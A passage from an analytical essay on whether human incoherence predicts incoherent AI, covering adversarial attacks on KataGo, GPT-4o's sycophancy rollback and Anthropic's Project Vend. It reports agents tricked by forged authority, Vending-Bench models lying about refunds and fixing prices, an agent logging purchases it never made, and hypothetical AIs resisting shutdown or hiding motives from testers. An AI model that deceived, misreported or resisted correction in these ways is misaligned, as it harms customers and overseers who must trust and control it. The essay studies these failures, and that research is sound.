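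### Repairing a Go program

The most precise measurements of repeated repair come from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones by enclosing them. The flaws were blunders rather than preference cycles, so the measurements are evidence about how well repairs generalise, not about incoherence itself.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It picks its moves with a neural network, usually combined with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Using 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo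 to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, which ended the game.

The researchers patched this with a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer affect the result. The patched program was about as strong as before and could no longer lose in this way. They then trained an adversary against the patched version. This adversary loses to amateurs, but it found a different weakness in KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. This "cyclic" attack (named for the ring) won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

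In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding hand-made examples of the cyclic attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo over nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's network type had caused the vulnerability.

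The table shows how often adversaries won. The number of search steps that the defending program used is in brackets.

| Defence | Attack known before the repair | New attack on the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 99.9% before (no search), impossible after | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on hand-made examples, up to December 2023 | 97% before (4,096), 0% after | 65% (4,096) |
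| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 97% before (4,096), a few per cent after | 42% (65,536) |
| Different type of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Every fix worked against the attack it was designed for, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. The December 2023 network also lost 91% of games, at 512 steps of search, to a new attack that didn't involve rings. In this attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 steps.

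Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and the stones inside it. The differences are subtle to a person, and a novice who learns the basic defence can cope with all the variations. KataGo apparently learned to handle the shapes it had trained on, but not the general idea that covers the rest. Training on examples had therefore given it more habits, as narrow retraining might do for the travel assistant.

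The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary trained from an early starting point against the program from the nine-round experiment won 81% of games at 512 steps of search but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find those attacks, which in their experiment was 18 times what the retraining used.

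Flaws should be relatively easy to fix in Go programs, because the rules are fixed, the possible moves are few and the programs are far better than any human. But the tests were harsher than ordinary deployment in one respect, because the defending program stayed the same while the adversary practised against it. A company that monitors its AI system can notice an attack and respond before it does much damage.

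### A flaw that training created

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a flaw into GPT-4o with an update trained on what users liked. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then running in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

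OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early diagnosis. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. Competition between the two versions would have favoured the flawed one, at least at first, because the test users preferred it.

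OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flaw therefore reached a large share of ChatGPT users and was largely gone within five days. The helpful mutation in the earlier example would take at least 185,000 years to spread, and a population can't restore its earlier genes the way OpenAI restored its earlier model.

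A sycophantic model can give contradictory advice and still be coherent. It might encourage one user to quit her job and another to stay in an identical one, because each has hinted at what she wants to hear. A stable ranking that puts the user's approval first explains both answers. GPT-4o may therefore have become more consistent in pursuing users' approval, even though OpenAI didn't want it to.

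Restoring the old version removed the new flaw but left the model no more coherent than it had been in early April. OpenAI also announced a more lasting change to its procedures, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. Later models would then have to pass those tests, however much the weights had changed.

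### The shop that gave away its stock

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the later stage of an experiment in which the AI developer and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which began in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over Slack.

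Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but Anthropic reports that Claudius was offering them again within days.

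That reversal looks like a case of conflicting drives. Claudius had instructions to run a profitable business, but it also tended to please whoever was talking to it, which Anthropic suspects came from its training as a helpful assistant. Poor memory may have contributed, since the shop's history was too long for the model to read at once, so it had to rely on notes.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They rewrote the instructions and gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database and a display of what it had paid for each item. They did not train a model for shopkeeping, so any change in Claudius's dispositions came from the switch to newer general-purpose models.

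They also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Cash also approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model, which made Cash a poor check on any flaw that came from the model's weights.

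Anthropic had more success when it gave Claudius a checklist for researching a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. The quotes became higher and more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Several changes happened together, so it is hard to say how much any one contributed. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer attempts to exploit it.

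New customers soon found other ways to exploit the shop. Anthropic lent it to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tried both versions. Joanna Stern, in an account republished by To Vima, describes how the first version resisted until nearly 70 colleagues joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it made everything free, supposedly for a day. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and it complied. The improved version refused such requests for a while. Then a reporter presented forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended all profit-making, and after some discussion both Claudius and Cash accepted them.

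Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its priorities as its working memory filled up. Whatever the cause, the patches protected it from simple haggling but not from false claims of authority. This resembles the pattern in Go.

### What later shopkeepers got right and wrong

Newer agents have closed some of these gaps. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a letter that one journalist had forged on hotel notepaper to claim official approval for a request. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it recorded purchases it had not made and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he doubted humans could do much better with the original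 vending machine, though he has an interest in saying so.

Failure to stick to a policy has been more persistent. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, Observer, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten. Claudius had failed similarly with its discount codes more than a year earlier.

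Other flaws have disappeared in one model and returned in a later one. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which several Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped most of this behaviour and fixed prices less often. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deceptive negotiating tactics returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5. A correction to one model does not automatically pass to the next, whereas a gene that has spread through a population stays there unless selection or chance removes it.

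TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a fault nearly opposite to Claudius's softness. Opus 5 invented rival quotes to put pressure on suppliers, broke 11 truces with competitors and paid out only $8.54 in refunds. Claudius had wavered between making money and being nice. A shopkeeper that always puts profit first no longer has that conflict and is more coherent in that sense, but few owners would consider it fixed. The comparison is loose, since Opus 5 ran a simulated business and Claudius faced real customers.

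### Which flaws get a fix?

Developers fixed the flaws in these cases because people noticed them and could see the damage. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within a weekend. Claudius's losses appeared in the accounts, and its owner was also its developer, so the party losing money could also fix the problem, which is not usually the case.

Preference cycles are much harder to notice. If the travel assistant gives its three conflicting recommendations to three different customers, each may be satisfied and have no reason to complain. Only the developer sees all three conversations, and it would have to be looking for the pattern. The checks OpenAI described before the GPT-4o release included thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side comparisons. These measure whether people like an answer, not whether it is consistent with the answers other people received. Unless a developer tests for consistency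 directly, a cycle that harms no one will probably remain after every round of fixes.

Developers' fixes should make AI systems steadily harder to exploit in the ways that customers and adversaries have already tried. They give much weaker reasons to expect a single preference ranking behind a system's choices, because the easiest fix that ends the complaints is often a checklist or a line in the system prompt.

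### Selecting for obedience

Instructions are such an easy fix because developers have trained models to follow them. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentions that it already had extensive tests for the "instruction hierarchy", which determines whose instructions a model should put first when they conflict. Natural selection did not shape people to follow instructions in this way. A forager who adopted the goals of anyone who spoke to her would presumably have left fewer descendants than one who kept her own.

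Obedience can make a model's choices more consistent within a task. If an owner states clearly what she wants, the model can use her ranking of the options even if it has none of its own. But its consistency then depends on the instructions, and a model that accepts a developer's correction may also accept a stranger's. The forged board minutes changed Claudius's behavior in much the same way as Anthropic's new prompts had, by giving it new priorities.

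A corrigible AI system must therefore accept correction from the people responsible for it and reject it from everyone else. Lichtenberg reports that a *Fortune* staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and that Vendo refused. Since the request came from a customer, refusing may have been correct. To judge whether Vendo is corrigible, we would need to know whether it would have complied if Andon Labs had asked, and whether it could have distinguished Andon Labs from a customer.

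## How should the human case be weighed as evidence about AI?

Developers can choose which traits to train into a model, correct every copy at once and undo a change that goes wrong. Natural selection did none of this for people. These differences make human incoherence weaker evidence that AI will be incoherent, but they don't make it evidence that AI will be coherent.

### When evidence carries over

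Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation, but it is too faint for astronomers to detect. Some experimenters therefore study fluids that flow faster than sound beyond a certain point. Sound can't escape from that region, much as light can't escape from a black hole. Equations of the same form describe both systems, and in 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported an equivalent of Hawking's radiation in an ultracold gas.

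Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, argue that such a result can be evidence about black holes if the predictions for both systems depend on a common assumption. Success in the laboratory makes the assumption more credible, and with it the prediction about black holes. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question, because the argument works only if the physics used to describe black holes is adequate, and nobody has been able to check that.

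Human incoherence is evidence about AI only if the same causes are at work in both. Anyone who expects evolution and AI training to give similar results because both work by trial and error is assuming that they share those causes. Supporting that assumption requires studying the two processes.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on it. Let H be the claim that highly capable AI will be coherent, and give it a probability of 50% before considering humans. If the same causes determine whether people and AI systems become coherent, human incoherence has a probability of 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if it is false. If the causes are different, human incoherence has a probability of 0.6 either way. Let c be the chance that the causes are shared. Then:

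P(human incoherence | H) = 0.2c + 0.6(1 − c)

P(human incoherence | not H) = 0.8c + 0.6(1 − c)

Because H started at 50%, its new probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two. For example, if c is 0.5, the numbers are 0.4 and 0.7, and H's new probability is 0.4/1.1, or 36%.

| Chance that the causes are shared | Probability of human incoherence if H is true | Probability of human incoherence if H is false | New probability of H |
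|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 47% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |

In this example, the probability of H never rises above 50%, however different the two processes are. Anyone who thinks AI will probably be coherent needs a separate reason, such as evidence that training penalises preference cycles.

The starting figure must also leave out the human case. The philosopher Paul Bartha holds that analogies can't confirm anything, because what we know about the familiar system is already part of our background knowledge. Dardashti and colleagues answer that an experiment produces new evidence. But human incoherence is already known to anyone who thinks about AI. A researcher who starts at 50% partly because people are inconsistent, and then lowers the figure for the same reason, has counted that fact twice.

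Adding more examples of incoherence, such as company boards that vote in cycles, strengthens the case for AI incoherence only up to a point. Dardashti and colleagues show that confirmation levels off as experimenters add new kinds of laboratory system. Suppose AI incoherence is 80% likely if a general principle is true, namely that learners keep any inconsistency nobody tests for. Finding a thousand incoherent species could at most make us certain of the principle, and AI incoherence would still be only 80% likely.

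The chance that humans and AI share the cause of a flaw also differs from one flaw to another, so a single figure for all human incoherence hides this variation. The chance is low for a flaw that survived because natural selection's signal was too coarse, and higher for one that survived because it did little harm or saved effort. It is higher still for the habit of valuing options relative to their usual alternatives, since language models have shown the same bias in experiments.

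### Evolution as an analogy for training

Researchers have long debated whether evolution is a good guide to AI training, mostly in discussions of AI systems' goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to predict that training won't give AI systems the goals that developers intend. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of their book's online supplement, gives the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts from an urge and not from a plan to survive the winter. Natural selection produced the urge long before squirrels could have understood winter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour in training, and they suspect that this is how chatbots acquired a drive to flatter users. In their view, AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs each part for a purpose.

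Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which AI systems suddenly become much more capable and the methods that kept them aligned with human goals stop working. Those who expect one often cite the speed of human progress after millions of years of slow evolution. Pope attributes that speed to culture, which allowed people to pass on some of what they learned. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, almost all of which are lost when the animal dies. If even one part in 10,000 survived, he calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already keep much more of what their systems learn, so he sees no similar untapped source of rapid progress.

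He draws from this the general rule that if we understand what caused something in evolution, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution as evidence about it. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers may have to worry about fires, but they have nothing to learn from that company's explosions.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. In the numerical example, Pope's rule would set c to zero, which is right if we are sure that both of his conditions hold. But incoherence doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody has established why incoherence survived in humans. Until someone does, the differences between evolution and training are a reason to lower c, but not to zero.

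Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning during a person's lifetime. The human case is still relevant under that comparison, because people remain incoherent after decades of learning. But the experiments on market traders and relative values become more important, and calculations about genes and generations less important.

#### Can someone use the analogy selectively?

Yudkowsky and Soares can also seem selective about comparisons with evolution, accepting them when they predict unwanted goals but not when they might predict kindness. Elsewhere in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that training AI systems in a copy of our ancestors' environment would not produce human friendship. They doubt that even evolution would produce it again if it reran from the level of jellyfish, and they warn against broad biological analogies.

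The best defence is that these predictions depend on different causes. On their account, unintended goals arise because a process that selects only on behaviour will keep any inner mechanism that produces the right behaviour. Gradient descent and natural selection both work this way. Human friendship depended on a small genome and on the need to cooperate with particular other humans, and AI training has neither. It is consistent to accept an analogy only where the cause is shared. Pope can use the same defence if he wants to use facts about evolution elsewhere.

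But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe human motivation as a mess of contradictory urges, which arose because many pressures acted on our ancestors at once. If training, like natural selection, accepts whatever works, it could leave an AI system with conflicting drives as well as unintended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect a superintelligence to pass through a stage with many shallow drives, somewhat like a squirrel's. Predicting that it will end up pursuing its unintended goals coherently requires assuming that it will later reconcile these drives. A system that can rewrite itself could well do this, but the human case gives little support for it, since people can reflect on their urges and still have conflicting ones.

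Writers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same history. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a great success by evolution's standard because they are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical great ape species. Critics in the comments reply that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. They argue that a gene that gave its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours but lowered everyone's fertility would spread even if it drove the species to extinction. By that standard, people who choose to have fewer children than they could are a failure.

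The inference about incoherence does not depend on this dispute, because cyclic preferences are incoherent whether humans count as one of evolution's successes or one of its failures.

Language models are also linked to humans directly, through their training data. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that AI systems start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, which makes human concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Models could pick up human inconsistencies in the same way. If a model has cyclic preferences because the people it imitates have them, the human case is relevant even if gradient descent has nothing in common with natural selection.

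### Selective breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training. He suggests animal breeding as a closer one, because developers can shape training deliberately, as breeders do. He expects that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would have both traits across the range of behaviour we see today. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the process, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. He calls this conclusion much more tentative than the one people usually draw from evolution.

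Deliberate selection can change a trait much faster than natural selection does. In the earlier example, natural selection took 500 generations to raise average consistency by one standard deviation. Suppose instead that a breeder lets only the most consistent fifth of a population reproduce. The parents are then about 1.4 standard deviations above average, and with the same heritability of 0.2, the breeder's equation gives an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations per generation. The breeder needs only four generations to achieve the same gain, even though both processes work through genes.

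Human incoherence may therefore have lasted partly because nothing was selecting for consistency itself. AI developers, like animal breeders, can select for consistency only if they measure it. Breeders of working dogs value tractability, the readiness to be trained and directed. But a dog can come reliably when called and still prefer a ball to a rope, the rope to a stick, and the stick to the ball, and a breeder wouldn't notice or mind. Developers who select for helpfulness and obedience may likewise leave inconsistent preferences in place.

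Breeding can also improve the measured trait in a way the breeder didn't want. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, gives two examples. Choosing the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop can produce aggressive hens that stop their neighbours from laying. Selecting insects for smaller groups was meant to make them breed less, but it produced insects that ate larvae. Similarly, a developer who scored the travel assistant on how rarely customers rebook could get an assistant that ranks holidays consistently, or one that never mentions the alternatives.

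The optimist in the dialogue replies that these breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were rewarding, and that AI trainers can specify the behaviour they want in billions of examples. She points out that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, yet language models learn it from scratch. The pessimist answers that a system selected for seeming good to its trainers will of course seem good to them. The optimist's point is strong for behaviour that the examples cover, but weaker for preference cycles, which don't show up when examples are scored one at a time.

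#### Domesticated or feral?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer a different evolutionary argument. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish and power-seeking. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants leave more copies than others, and that descendants resemble their ancestors. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions.

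Boudry and Friederich accept this but think it shows very little, because dog breeding meets the conditions too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people prevented the aggressive animals from reproducing. It matters who does the selecting, and humans decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Engineers also copy improvements from one product line to another and make large changes with some idea of the results, so AI development is very different from blind evolution.

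Boudry and Friederich don't conclude that domestication makes AI safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. A capable system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real motives, which dogs can't do. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. That answers Hendrycks's argument about gradual evolution, but developers would still have to detect the deception. A model could also hide inconsistent preferences by taking more care when it recognises a test.

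Domestication ends if AI systems start to copy themselves without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. Blind selection could then shape them, though intelligent systems might instead plan their own development. When a shopping assistant wastes money, its user bears the loss, but a feral system that had to buy its own computing power would make fewer copies of itself if it kept losing money on circular trades. Selection would then favour coherent systems, and also ones that people couldn't shut down.

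### When measurements replace the analogy

For an AI system that already exists, the human case soon stops mattering. In the earlier example, human incoherence lowered the probability of H from 50% to 36%. Suppose researchers then run independent tests, each four times as likely to find coherence if H is true as if it is false.

| Tests that find coherence | Probability of H, ignoring humans | Probability of H, including humans |
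|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 94% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |

After three such tests, the human case makes a difference of about one percentage point. But in actual results, more capable models do better on some tests of coherence and not on others.

However, H is about highly capable AI, and researchers can test only current systems. Those systems are an analogue for later ones, as the fluid is for the black hole. They are a closer analogue than humans because later systems will probably inherit many of their training methods. But if those methods change a great deal, the tests become less informative. A test might then be only one and a half times as likely to find coherence if H is true as if it is false, rather than four times as likely, and the human case would keep more of its influence.

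Humans may be the better guide in some respects. A person keeps learning for decades, remembers past choices and pursues projects that last for years, whereas most current language models start each conversation with the same weights and little or no memory of earlier ones. If developers build systems that learn continuously and manage their own affairs for years, the way people handle conflicts between long-term desires could be better evidence about those systems than a current model's answers to isolated questions. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar argument, that human evolution is our only example of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence. The optimist prefers evidence from this century about how neural networks learn.

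Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments before AI systems become dangerous, but warns that we won't get clear evidence about which analogies are right. A practical way to compare the human case with older models is to use both to predict how new systems will behave. For example, if the human case suggests that a new kind of system will keep a particular bias, and results from older models suggest that it will lose it, observing the system tests both analogies.

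### From incoherent to corrigible

Even if the human case shows that AI will stay incoherent, it doesn't follow that AI will stay corrigible. An AI system might prefer project A to project B, B to C, and C to A, and prefer all three to being switched off. It would have no stable favourite among its projects, but would still have a reason to resist shutdown whichever one it was working on.

Someone whose choices between foods or investments form cycles will still struggle against a kidnapper. If human behaviour is any guide to AI, it is evidence that an agent can be incoherent and still strongly resist control. Natural selection never favoured people for letting others shut them down, and the comparison with breeding suggests that corrigibility comes from selecting for it.

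A coherent system could also be corrigible, if its stable ranking of goals put accepting correction from the people responsible for it first. Whether developers can train such a ranking is a separate problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect training to produce a substitute, such as a drive to look cooperative, while Christiano is more hopeful.

Incoherence can make corrigibility less reliable. A system might prefer shutdown to continuing its task, continuing to handing the task to another copy, and handing it over to shutdown. It would then accept shutdown when the alternative is to continue, but refuse when it could hand the task over. Variation between runs can also make corrigibility less reliable. If a model accepts shutdown 99% of the time and a developer tries to stop 1,000 copies, about 10 will refuse.

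In the numerical example, an even chance of shared causes gives a 64% probability that highly capable AI will be incoherent. If a quarter of incoherent systems reliably accepted shutdown, the probability of a system that is both incoherent and corrigible would fall to 16%. The one-quarter figure is invented, and nothing in the human case supports a high figure.

Thornley's proposal for shutdownable agents doesn't depend on this inference, because trainers would deliberately reward the one gap in preferences the proposal needs. Inconsistencies that survive training by accident could have nothing to do with being switched off.
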